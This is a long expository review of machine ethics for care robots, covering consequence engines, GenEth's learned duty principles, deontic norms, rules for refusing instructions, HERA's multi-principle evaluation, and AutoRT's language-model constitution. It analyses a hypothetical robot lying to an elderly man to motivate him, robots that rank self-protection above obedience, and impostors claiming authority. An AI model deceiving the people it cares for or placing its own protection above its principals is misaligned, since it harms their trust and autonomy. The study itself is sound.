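The ethical layer evaluates what its model predicts a person will do, so it can apply its rules correctly and still produce the wrong action if the prediction is wrong. If a person glances at the safe location while walking towards the dangerous one, the NAO's layer predicts a safe arrival and does not intervene. If the person glances at the dangerous location while walking towards the safe one, it blocks somebody who was in no danger. Both errors come from the same estimate of gaze direction, but the first leaves a person unprotected and the second restricts their freedom.

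Even simple predictions about movement can fail. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a test in which two robots with consequence engines walked towards each other, each assuming that the other would continue straight ahead. In four of five runs they passed without difficulty. In the fifth, both turned the same way at once and kept stepping into each other's path, as pedestrians sometimes do. They soon got past each other because they corrected their predictions with each new position reading.

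Errors about what a person wants or understands are harder to correct. In some of Winfield's experiments, the robot called out "danger!" and the "human" could reply that it had understood. If it did, the robot changed its model of that human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on towards the danger. This is a reasonable way to respect an informed choice, but someone with dementia might say "OK, understood" out of politeness, and the robot would then stand aside when the person needed help. A position sensor would show the mistake only as the person approached the danger, and if the danger were a missed dose of medication, the sensor might show nothing for hours.

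Small errors can change the outcome. In the twelve-hour table, the nurse option scores 0.3 higher than the charger option. If the robot overestimates the user's safety without the medicine by slightly more than 0.1, the difference falls below the 0.2 margin. The layer then keeps the controller's original choice, and the robot goes to its charger.

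## Choosing every action by ethical duties

Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer only sometimes overrides the controller that directs the robot towards its goals. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who set out the programme for machine ethics in 2007, instead designed robots that use ethical duties to choose every action. Their robot scores each action it could take next against a list of duties, ranks the actions and performs the top one. Reminding a patient, calling a nurse and recharging the battery are all ranked together.

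The Andersons call this case-supported, principle-based behaviour. The principle is a rule for ranking any two actions, and the cases are the ethicists' judgements that a program used to learn the rule. In *GENETH*, Anderson wanted such principles to guide "all behavior" of autonomous systems, though later versions of the claim cover only ethically significant behaviour. In practice, the robot uses the principle to select a goal, such as reminding the patient, and ordinary software plans how to walk to the patient.

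### The medication reminder

The Andersons presented their first robot of this kind in October 2010, in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. It was a NAO that could find a patient, bring medicine, talk, and email an overseer, usually a doctor. They believed it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

The robot balances three duties: to ensure that the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. Philosophers call such duties prima facie because each one applies unless a weightier one overrides it. For example, a person may break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. The robot violates the patient's autonomy if it reminds the patient too often or notifies the overseer too soon.

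For each medicine, the overseer enters the time it is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm takes to develop, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and these levels change over time. It reminds the patient once reminding ranks above not reminding under the principle. If the patient refuses, the robot accepts the refusal unless the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, in which case it emails the overseer.

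Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a principle for that last step in exact form. Preventing harm and respecting autonomy each run from −1 (violated) to 1 (satisfied), and benefit runs from −2 to 2. Δ is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying. The robot should notify if at least one of these lines is true:

> Δharm prevention ≥ 1
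>
> Δbenefit ≥ 3
>
> Δharm prevention ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1  (12)

In their example, notifying scores 1 on harm prevention and −1 on autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and 1. The differences are 2 and −2, so the first line is true and the robot notifies. For a mild supplement that prevents no harm and whose benefit never exceeds 1, the difference in benefit is at most 2. The autonomy difference of −2 rules out the third line, so the robot leaves the patient alone.

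### How GenEth learns a principle

Philosophers who defend prima facie duties have mostly said that it is obvious in each case which duty should prevail, but a robot needs something more definite. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, in Philosophy Now, describes a procedure the Andersons borrowed from John Rawls, which is to generalise from intuitions about particular cases, test the generalisation on further cases, and repeat. Anderson, Anderson and Armen first automated it in MedEthEx, a system for a type of dilemma with three duties and 18 possible combinations of them. Four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest.

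*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a general version that uses a dialogue with ethicists. Its worked example is a car that can take control from its driver.

An ethicist first enters a case into GenEth, along with the preferable action. In one example, the driver has moved into a clear lane to avoid an object, so the car should not take control. The ethicist then names the features that matter (preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy) and rates how strongly each action shows them. GenEth infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature and subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. The result is (0, 0, 2), because the two actions differ only on autonomy. Reversing the subtraction gives (0, 0, −2), a negative case that the principle must exclude.

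GenEth starts with a minimum of −2 for each of the three differences, which is low enough that the principle accepts everything. It then raises these minimums until the principle rejects the negative case. Here it only has to raise the third, which gives (−2, −2, −1).

In the second case the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the ethicist thinks the car should take control. The differences are (0, 2, −2), which the existing minimums wrongly reject, while they accept the opposite. GenEth therefore tightens the first set to (−2, −1, −1) and adds another, (−2, 1, −2), which an action meets simply by being better at keeping the car in lane. Each set of minimums is a clause, and the finished principle has this form:

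> p(a₁, a₂) is true if, in at least one clause j, Δd_i ≥ v_ij for every duty i  (13)

Here p(a₁, a₂) means that action a₁ is ethically preferable to a₂, Δd_i is the difference between them on duty i, and v_ij is the minimum that clause j sets for that duty. The learning technique, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that hold for all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

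If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects a contradiction. Either one verdict is wrong or the description has left something out, in which case the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. This is probably the most useful part of the program for ethicists, since it makes them say what distinguishes two cases they had judged intuitively.

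Most of the robots in earlier sections add up weighted scores. Anderson and Anderson reject that method for duties, and report an earlier proof that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact. They also want to be able to trace a decision to a clause, and the clause to the cases behind it. Their method needs few examples, which suits ethics because agreed cases are scarce. The drawback is that a handful of cases then determines how the robot ranks many pairs of actions that nobody has judged.

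### The test against five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 matched the system's, or about 88 percent. On every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system.

That figure slightly overstates the agreement. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 percent. Also, 60 percent of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, so it was certain to return the answers it had been given. Agreement on those cases shows that outside ethicists share the project's judgements, but only the other 11 or so questions test whether the principles extend to new cases.

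Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise agreement among the ethicists. It probably would, though partly by cueing them to focus on those features.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that the ethicists agreed more clearly about medication reminders. But once a patient refuses the medication, reminding them again can become an attempt to change their mind.

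### The eldercare robot

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2019), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the method to a robot with more to choose from, which Anderson and colleagues built both in simulation and as a physical machine. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out its six actions:

| Action | What the robot does |
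|---|---|
| Charge | Recharges until its battery is full enough |
| Remind | Tells the patient that a medicine is due and brings it |
| Engage | Approaches a patient who has not moved for some time |
| Warn | Tells a patient who refuses or does not respond that it will notify an overseer |
| Notify | Contacts the overseer if the warning has no effect |
| Seek task | Returns to a position where it waits for work |

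The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low and whether the patient has refused a medicine. A decision tree, a branching series of tests on those facts, then scores each action from −2 to 2 on each of seven duties: honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. Finally, a principle with ten clauses sorts the actions.

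Recharging counts towards readiness, and the robot weighs it against the other actions. Suppose no medicine is due and the patient is equally safe whatever the robot does. Under the published scores, seeking a task scores 1 for doing good and −1 for readiness, while charging scores −1 for doing good and 1 for readiness. One clause lets an action that does more good be up to three steps worse on readiness. Here the gap is two, so the robot seeks a task. If the gap grows to four, the widest the scale allows, that clause no longer applies and another puts charging first. At exactly three, both clauses hold and the robot may do either.

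The Andersons treat such choices as ethical because even staying awake uses energy and shortens a machine's working life, which affects what it can do for people later.

The robot ranks its actions differently when a medicine has just come due. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), a set of slides on the same robot, shows scores for this case in which reminding honours a commitment and every other action breaks one. Reminding therefore ranks first, ahead of charging, although it is two steps worse for readiness.

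### Duties in place of drives

The duties make up a motivational system because they supply the robot's reasons to act as well as its limits. Their levels change with time and events, as homeostatic drives do, and the robot switches to another action when the order of priority changes. Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with an imagined day in the life of an eldercare robot. A resident who is busy talking puts off his medicine, and the robot accepts the delay. Later, when he will soon be in pain without it, the robot reminds him again. He ignores the reminder, so the robot tells a nurse. Its battery is now low, and it returns to its charger.

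Maggie's drives measure what the robot lacks, while most of these duties concern what happens to somebody else. The duty to minimise non-interaction looks most like Maggie's loneliness and could have the same drawback, but the published principle sets a limit that Maggie's equations lacked. An action preferred only because it provides more interaction can be at most one step worse for the patient's autonomy.

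Some action always comes first in a ranking, so the robot cannot get stuck as it could under a governor. Anderson and Anderson stress that ethical behaviour includes helping people, which a robot that only vets actions may never do. But ranking does not rule out any action, so if every action violates some duty and none satisfies any, the robot still picks from those that violate duties least.

### Scoring the care robot's three options

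The care robot's scores below are those Liao and colleagues publish for a refused medicine, except that recharging gets 2 for readiness instead of 1 because the care robot's battery is low and their robot's was full. The two duties not shown score 0 throughout.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Preventing harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
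| Recharge | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Notify the nurse | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Subtracting the recharging row from the notifying row gives (0, −2, 2, 0, −2). The seventh clause of the published principle requires an action to be at least one step better than the alternative at preventing harm and no worse at preventing immobility. The action may be up to one step worse on commitments, up to two steps worse on good, and any amount worse on readiness and autonomy. Notifying meets these conditions, so it ranks above recharging. Recharging ranks above giving another reminder because it is better on two duties and equal on the rest.

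The full robot would warn the user before notifying the nurse, because the two actions score the same except on autonomy, where warning loses one step and notifying loses two. The warning gives the user a chance to reconsider or explain before anyone else hears about the refusal. It also puts pressure on the user, since someone who wants to keep the matter private now has a reason to swallow the tablet.

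If the delay is harmless, every score for preventing harm becomes 0. No clause then ranks notifying above recharging, and the robot goes to its charger. But if notifying is even one step better at preventing harm, the seventh clause ranks it first again, whatever the scores for autonomy. The robot therefore treats a user who has thought carefully about stopping a medicine the same as one who is confused. That may be right for insulin, but it seems too strong when skipping a tablet would do only slight harm.

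### Who supplies the judgements and the scores

The project's ethicist developed the seven duties with GenEth and supplied the examples behind the decision tree. The Andersons have defended this reliance on experts since their 2007 article in *AI Magazine*, where they wrote that ethics takes much study and experience, even though everyone makes ethical decisions daily. They also point out that GenEth has no built-in duties and takes them all from the cases.

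The choice of cases is very important because GenEth adds a duty only when an ethicist names the feature behind it, often to resolve a contradiction. Privacy is not among the robot's seven duties. If no ethicist enters a case in which privacy decides the answer, no contradiction arises, and the robot never weighs what the nurse will learn. People who receive care might well suggest such a case, but the published procedure includes only ethicists. Agreement among ethicists also doesn't show what the public would accept when somebody refuses medication.

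In Scientific American, the Andersons say that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. They expect such disagreement to be rare, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. GenEth can show whether a dispute is about which features matter, how strongly they are present or how much they count.

The rule is sensible for deciding whether to put a robot into a job, but much harder to follow once the robot is in somebody's home. If ethicists disagree about whether to report a patient's refusal, the robot cannot stay neutral, because it goes along with the patient's choice if it says nothing and overrides that choice if it calls the nurse. Nor can it leave the decision to a human when the disagreement is about whether to contact that human.

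A more practical problem is that the eldercare robot's scores depend entirely on the ten yes-or-no facts, which record that the patient refused a medicine but not which medicine or why. The scores are therefore the same for a heart tablet and a vitamin pill. The 2010 reminder handled this better because a doctor specified how harmful each missed dose would be and how quickly the harm would develop. Combining the two designs looks feasible, though it would still rely on the doctor's estimates.

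Dennis and Fisher note that ethical reasoning systems, including GenEth, have mostly relied on very simple evidence or on information supplied ready-made. They also find it odd that one list of duties contains both readiness, which is mainly about battery charge, and something as abstract as the patient's good. Responding to a related worry, Anderson and Anderson argue that time and probability do not belong in the principle because they only affect the values that another part of the system must work out. That keeps the principle simple, but the scores are whole numbers with no indication of confidence, so a refusal that the robot may have misheard counts as much as a clear one.

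Liao and colleagues accept that perceptions are often unreliable. In their example, the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged, and the existing robot cannot detect the conflict. They add a logic of competing arguments in which a known battery fault defeats the claim that the battery is full, so the robot concludes that the battery is low.

The same logic is meant to let the robot explain its actions. The Andersons had long presented explanation as a main advantage of explicit principles, but this paper concedes that the existing version could not explain its actions because too much of its knowledge was implicit. With the addition, the robot could report that it rejected charging because a warning does more to prevent harm, and cite the clause. It still could not explain why missing this particular tablet counts as harm, since it takes that score from the decision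 tree.

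## Social norms and the refusal of instructions

The Andersons' eldercare robot has the same seven duties wherever it works, but many social norms depend on the setting. Customers in a café expect each other to queue for coffee, but guests in a friend's kitchen do not. A robot that follows such norms has to recognise which ones apply in its current situation and needs a way to respond when somebody tells it to break one.

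### Writing a norm for a robot

A machine-readable norm needs at least a context, an action and a status, which marks the action as obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Deontic logic, which Arkin and colleagues wanted for healthcare, can express all three:

> C ⇒ O(A), C ⇒ F(A) or C ⇒ P(A)  (14)

C is the context, A is the action, and O, F and P mean that the action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Forbidding an action is the same as requiring the robot not to do it, and in standard deontic logic an action is permitted exactly when it is not forbidden. A program given a norm against entering the bathroom can therefore derive that the robot must stay out.

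Norms can conflict, so each one also needs a priority. A designer might give the care robot these four:

| Priority | Context | Status | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing the overdue dose could cause serious harm | Obligatory | Tell the nurse |
| 2 | The user has asked for privacy | Forbidden | Share health information |
| 3 | The user has refused within the past hour | Forbidden | Ask again |
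| 4 | A dose is overdue | Obligatory | Remind the user |

If the user refuses a heart tablet and asks the robot to keep quiet, the first two norms conflict and the robot tells the nurse. If the tablet is a vitamin, the first norm does not apply, so the robot respects the request. The Andersons' eldercare robot gave both cases the same scores. The improvement over that robot comes entirely from the context column, and a person still has to specify which medicines are dangerous to miss.

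One fixed order may not suit every situation. In Dennis and Fisher's ETHAN system, the order depends on the context. A planner for an unmanned aircraft labels each possible plan with the principles it would break, such as avoiding collisions or obeying the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then ranks the plans by the policy for that context.

A robot may also be unsure whether a norm exists. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, combine deontic logic with Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents support as a range instead of a single probability. Suppose 60 percent of a robot's evidence suggests that a household forbids entering bedrooms without knocking, 10 percent suggests that it does not, and the rest is unclear. Support for the norm lies between 0.6 and 0.9. With no evidence, the range would be 0 to 1, and with much contradictory evidence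 it would be a narrow band around 0.5. A single probability of 0.5 could describe either case. The difference matters because a robot with no evidence could learn by watching, while one with contradictory evidence should probably ask somebody.

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, take the human norm system as their model. They propose that this system combines a general logical format with flexible learning, represents norms in a structured way, activates the norms relevant to the context, and updates continuously. Continuous updating poses a difficulty for manufacturers because a robot that keeps revising its norms may not behave in a home as it did in testing.

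### What moral competence requires

Norms belong to a larger set of abilities. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, argue that any robot that works with people, looks after them or helps them must have moral competence. Malle is a psychologist at Brown University and Scheutz a computer scientist at Tufts University. They divide human moral competence into four components and ask how a robot could acquire each:

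1. a system of norms, with the language and concepts needed to communicate about them
2. moral cognition and affect
3. moral decision-making and action
4. moral communication

A robot can have some of these without the others. The Andersons' eldercare robot, for example, could choose an action based on its duties before it could explain the choice.

Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that designers cannot produce this competence by patching an ordinary robot. If the robot's rule selects a wrong action in some situation, the designer can add a list of forbidden actions, but the robot may then do nothing, as the care robot did under its governor. Forbidding inaction as well forces the robot to pick a permitted action, but it may meet a situation in which every action is forbidden. It could then pick the action with the highest utility, a number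 for how desirable the action is, but that number may not reflect how serious each wrong is. The designer could include moral considerations in the utility, but other considerations would still count. A robot might then call for help and wait beside a badly wounded person because carrying them to hospital would use too much energy.

Scheutz explains convincingly why a filter is not enough on its own. His case is weaker when he proposes that robots reason explicitly about obligations, norms and values, as people do. He concedes that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of, and that people often disagree about the dilemmas he wants robots to handle.

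### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

As robots become more capable, people will ask them for more things that they could do but should not. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, separate understanding an instruction from accepting it. Somebody can understand the question "Could you deliver the package?" perfectly well and still decline. The two researchers list five conditions for acceptance, shown here with reasons that the care robot might have to refuse:

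| Condition | Question | Possible reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do it? | It has no program for giving injections |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to do it? | Its arm is broken |
| Priority and timing | Can it do it right now? | It is helping the user to stand |
| Social role | Does its role oblige it to do this? | A visitor wants to change its settings |
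| Permissibility | Would it break a norm? | The user asks for a double dose |

Most earlier robots could refuse only because they lacked the knowledge or ability. Briggs and Scheutz added reasoning about roles and norms to DIARC, their laboratory's robot control architecture. Its main rule is:

> obl(robot, φ) ∧ ¬per(robot, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(robot, φ)  (15)

Here φ is the result that the speaker wants. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to achieve φ and not permitted to leave φ undone. These two conditions are equivalent in standard deontic logic, but DIARC uses different information to evaluate each. Obligation depends on the speaker's role. The robot is obligated to do what a supervisor wants, except for certain goals that only an administrator may order. It is permitted to leave φ undone whenever the action could harm anyone, including the robot itself.

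That safety principle is very broad because it ignores how likely or serious the harm is and treats damage to the robot like an injury to a person. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that it reverses the priority of Asimov's Second and Third Laws, since the robot disobeys orders that would lead it to harm itself. The principle would let the care robot refuse almost any request for privacy about medicine, because keeping quiet about a missed tablet could harm the user, even if the tablet was a vitamin.

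### The robot at the edge of the table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rules on a NAO humanoid, which sat down and stood up when a person told it to. The person then told it to walk forward, although it was facing the edge of a table. The robot had no recorded reason to object, so it adopted the goal. Its walking program first checked the sonar, found no surface ahead and stopped. The robot replied that it could not comply because there was no support in front of it.

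When the person repeated the order, the robot refused at an earlier stage. It now had a record of the missing support and inferred that walking a metre forward might harm it, so it did not adopt the goal and objected that the action was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, and the robot said "Okay" and walked forward when ordered again.

The promise works because the rule about edges allows exceptions, and the promise evidently counts as one. The robot can then no longer infer that walking is unsafe, so it may no longer refuse and must follow the order. The drop is still there, but Briggs and Scheutz do not explain why the sonar check that stopped the first attempt does not stop the last one. They also do not describe any check on whether the person is near enough to catch the robot.

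The care robot would face similar promises. A user who declines a tablet might say, "I'll take it after lunch." Accepting this is easier to defend than walking off a table because of a promise, since the robot can check the dispenser after lunch and ask again. At the table's edge, the robot would fall before it could correct its mistake. An exception based on a promise should therefore expire at a set time, and the robot should be able to check whether the person kept the promise.

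Briggs and Scheutz also showed the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and rejecting an order from someone without the authority to give it. These demonstrations show that the parts work together, but they wrote the robot's explanations case by case and left systematic tests to later work.

### One situation under several principles

The NAO had only one ethical principle, safety. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents software that judges the same action under several principles. To use HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a designer describes the situation in a causal agency model, which lists the available actions, their consequences, the causal links between them and what the robot intends by each action. The model also assigns whole-number utilities to actions and consequences. HERA then checks each action against each principle.

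One of their examples is a robot that has to persuade an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise and eat healthily. He is unmotivated, so the robot considers telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. The model contains this chain:

> lie → false belief → motivation → exercise → health  (16)

The false belief has a utility of −1, good health 5 and poor health −5. The robot intends only the good health.

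Under the utilitarian principle, an action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying has −5, so the principle requires the robot to lie.

The principle of double effect permits harm as a side effect of a good result but never as a means to it. HERA splits the principle into five conditions: the act itself must not be bad, the agent must not intend anything bad, the agent must intend something good, nothing bad may be a means to the good result, and the good must outweigh the bad. The lie fails only the fourth condition. To test that condition, HERA removes the false belief from the model and leaves the lie in place. If Mr Smith does not believe the robot, he does not exercise and his health does not improve. The false belief is therefore a means to improving his health, so the principle forbids the lie.

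Lindner and colleagues also include a Pareto principle, which forbids an action if an alternative improves something without making anything worse. Here each option is better than the other in one respect, so the principle permits both.

| Principle | Lie | Do not lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |

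The entry is "not applicable" because Lindner and colleagues model refraining from an action as having no direct consequences. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that double effect permits the robot to refrain. The difference matters for a robot that relies on this principle alone, because in the table one action is forbidden and refraining has no verdict.

Changing the utilities affects the first two principles differently. The utilitarian principle permits the lie unless the false belief's utility is below −10, twice the magnitude of good health's utility. Double effect forbids the lie at −1 but would permit it at 0. Both principles would therefore permit the lie if the designer considered white lies harmless.

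Double effect can also permit more than its name suggests. In another example, HERA uses the principle to permit a crew to save three people on a sinking boat by throwing the heaviest person overboard. That person would have drowned anyway, so under HERA's definition of cause, throwing them overboard does not cause their death. The same definition would let a care robot discount an injury that a patient would have suffered anyway.

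HERA does not choose between conflicting principles. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the robot could treat the conflict as a sign of uncertainty, then hesitate and ask a person. This is sensible when there is time, but asking Mr Smith whether to deceive him would reveal the deception.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) considers HERA more flexible than other approaches, but objects that a person has to build the causal models in advance. Lindner and colleagues add that the models do not represent the people affected. HERA therefore cannot distinguish someone who bears a harm and also receives the benefit, as Mr Smith does, from someone who is harmed for another person's sake.

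### When a question sounds like agreement

A robot that would never carry out an immoral instruction may still seem willing to. Dialogue software tends to ask a clarifying question as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before checking whether the request is acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, found that this was true even of DIARC, the only architecture they knew of that had both moral reasoning and clarifying questions. If a person told such a robot to punch Sean, and there were two Seans, it might ask which one, implying that it was willing to punch one of them.

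Jackson and Williams tested the effect on 60 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Two failed an attention check, which left 29 in each of two groups. All participants first watched a video in which a Pepper humanoid told a person that an experiment was still running on a laboratory computer. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. One group next watched a video in which the person told the robot to knock over "the computer" and the robot asked whether to knock over the one on the left or the right. The control group saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Both groups then answered the two questions again.

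Permissibility ratings rose more in the group that saw the request to knock over a computer. The difference was large, about one standard deviation on both questions, but with so few participants it could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. The results were consistent with earlier studies in which people read a similar dialogue.

The experiment doesn't show that the robot's question caused the change. The control group never saw a person ask for something immoral, so the request alone may have made the act seem more acceptable. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this, and also acknowledge that hearing about the act repeatedly may have had an effect. A third group that saw the same request followed by a refusal would help separate these explanations. Viewers may also have concluded that the computers were not important, which would change their view of the facts but not their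 norms. The study measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it gives no evidence about how people behave or how long the effect lasts.

Designers still have good reason to make the robot check whether every interpretation of an ambiguous instruction is acceptable before it asks for clarification, because a question that implies consent misrepresents what the robot will do. Suppose a relative tells the care robot to "give her the tablets", and the cupboard holds both the user's tablets and her husband's. Asking which bottle to bring would imply that either was acceptable. The robot could instead offer to bring the user's own tablets, or refuse if she has already had her dose.

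Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* that the wording of a refusal also matters. Jackson and Williams planned to compare plain refusals, rebukes, and questions that draw attention to the norm. They thought tactful responses might even reinforce the norm. They also expected a robot to sound more natural refusing to damage laboratory equipment than refusing to damage "things" or "either of these two computers". Scheutz reports earlier experiments in which people accepted a robot's disobedience for the good of the team, as long as the robot justified it. In a home, however, a full justification may reveal too much. If a visitor asks the care robot to fetch some tablets, the answer "her doctor has stopped those" would justify a refusal but disclose medical information that the visitor may have no right to hear.

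### Conflicting norms and whose norms count

Scheutz describes a robot that looks after a person who can barely move. One morning the person is in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot has a goal of keeping the pain low and knows that the drug would be harmless, but it must consult a remote supervisor before it gives any drug, and the connection is down.

If the robot must consult its supervisor before relieving pain, the person suffers for no reason, but if pain relief takes priority, the robot may hand out drugs whenever the supervisor is slow to answer. Scheutz expects a human carer to consider how bad the pain is and whether they could later justify breaking the rule. A designer could write a narrow exception that allows the robot to give one standard dose if the supervisor has been out of reach for a set time and the records show no risk, and requires it to report the dose later.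 This would resolve the example, but only because somebody had anticipated it, and Scheutz is mainly worried about situations that nobody has foreseen.

Conflicts between norms are harder to resolve when the norms belong to different people. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a robot works for the person in front of it, for the relatives or medical provider who bought it, or for the wider community. In one of their examples, these interests are compatible. Occupational therapists want a child patient to learn to steer a vehicle, so the system withholds some of the automatic help that would keep the child from hitting obstacles. Arnold and Scheutz do not consider this deceptive, since the child could know how the system works and benefit just as much. Mr Smith's robot does not meet that standard, because its plan works only if he believes something false.

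Arnold and Scheutz (2022) later argued in *Extended Norms* that norms should not exist only as representations inside the robot, because people may have to negotiate what a norm requires as they work with the robot. The care robot's user and the nurse could agree in advance which refusals it will report, and revise the list when the medicines change.

Expectations also vary across cultures and households. Some families expect adult children to be told about a parent's illness, and others regard that as an intrusion. HERA can learn such values from praise and disapproval. It assumes that people praise a good thing with a probability of 0.8 and a bad thing with a probability of 0.2, and the reverse for disapproval. If the care robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that telling the family is good, a daughter's praise raises this to 0.8, and a complaint from the user then returns it to 0.5.

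The calculation treats the two reactions as evidence about a single fact, although they come from people with different interests and the information is about only one of those people. A robot that learned this way would also favour whoever commented most often, which could be a talkative relative instead of a quiet patient. It would need some way to decide whose approval counts for which norm. Nallur describes how to choose a norm when agents disagree as an open question.

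### False claims of authority

Equation 15 assumes that the robot already knows each speaker's role. Briggs and Scheutz do not describe how the robot would verify a role, so anyone it wrongly recorded as an administrator could give it an administrator's orders. A visitor to the home might tell the care robot that he is the new nurse and ask for a list of the user's medicines. Jackson and Williams warn that robots will inevitably receive instructions from ignorant or malicious people, and note that even children have abused robots out of curiosity.

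A password or voice recognition would stop some impostors, but a strict check could also shut out a genuine stand-in nurse during an emergency. The robot could ask for more or less proof depending on the instruction. It should usually stop moving when anybody tells it to, since obeying an impostor would do little harm. Before it releases medical records or sets aside a safety rule, it should confirm the instruction with somebody it already knows.

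Checking identity would not detect a false statement from a person with real authority. If the user's son says the doctor has cancelled the heart tablet, the norm about telling the nurse no longer seems to apply, much as the promise to catch the NAO removed its reason to refuse. Even if the robot recognises the son correctly, it may still need to ask the doctor.

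## Written rules for robots run by language and vision models

DIARC and HERA can apply a norm only after somebody has translated it into logic, whereas a language model accepts it in ordinary English. A designer can therefore give a robot a written list of rules, or robot constitution, and rely on the model to interpret it wherever the robot is. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists in 2009 still said they could not build in Asimov's laws because the laws "are in English". That obstacle has gone, but a model may misinterpret a rule or fail to follow it.

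### How these robots choose an action

Many of these robots run on two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a recent example from Google DeepMind. A reasoning model takes in video and the user's request, plans the steps, and passes each one to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and words into motor commands. The reasoning model then checks the robot's progress and retries any step that fails. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), developers declare the action model and other controls, such as navigation software, as tools that the reasoning model can call.

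Action selection therefore happens twice. If a user asks for her tablets, the planner might choose "pick up the white bottle", and the action model then chooses how to move the arm. Written rules mostly affect the first choice, and they can do so at four points:

| Where the rule acts | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's prompt | The planner receives the rules along with the request | It may not follow them |
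| A separate judge | Another model, or another call to the same one, compares each proposal with the rules | It may share the planner's mistakes |
| Training | Developers train the model to reason about safety limits | It is hard to tell what the model has learned |
| A guard on the plan | Software checks the plan against constraints in formal logic | The constraints may not fit the real scene |

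### The AutoRT constitution

An early constitution for real robots comes from Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*. Over seven months, 53 robots at Google DeepMind made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings to collect training data. Most had one arm on a wheeled base. A language model invented their tasks, so the researchers gave it rules about which tasks to propose:

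| Group | Rules |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Do not injure a human; protect yourself unless this breaks the first rule; obey people unless this breaks either of the others |
| Safety | No tasks involving people, animals or other living things; no sharp objects; no electrical objects |
| Embodiment | Lift nothing heavier than a book; attempt nothing that needs two arms |
| Guidance | Follow the human's command, if there is one |

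Ahn and colleagues adapted their foundational rules from Asimov's laws but dropped the clause about harm through inaction, because their robots had limited agency. They also put self-protection above obedience, as Briggs and Scheutz had done, because they thought people were more likely to endanger the robots than to be endangered by them.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, described the scene. A language model with the constitution in its prompt then proposed tasks. A second prompt, also containing the constitution, filtered these tasks by assigning each one to a simple picking program, a vision-language-action model or a remote human operator, or by rejecting it with a reason.

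Neither prompt had any influence once the arm was moving, so the robot then depended on ordinary safeguards. It paused if the force on its joints passed a limit. Somebody had to keep every robot in sight unless staff had fenced off the area. Staff also removed dangerous objects in advance.

The researchers judged 31 of 259 sampled task proposals to be unsafe or impossible. The filter rejected 17 of these and 28 acceptable tasks, so the share of acceptable tasks among those remaining rose only from 88 to 93 percent. The 14 unsafe or impossible tasks that it missed were all meant for remote operators, who refused to do them.

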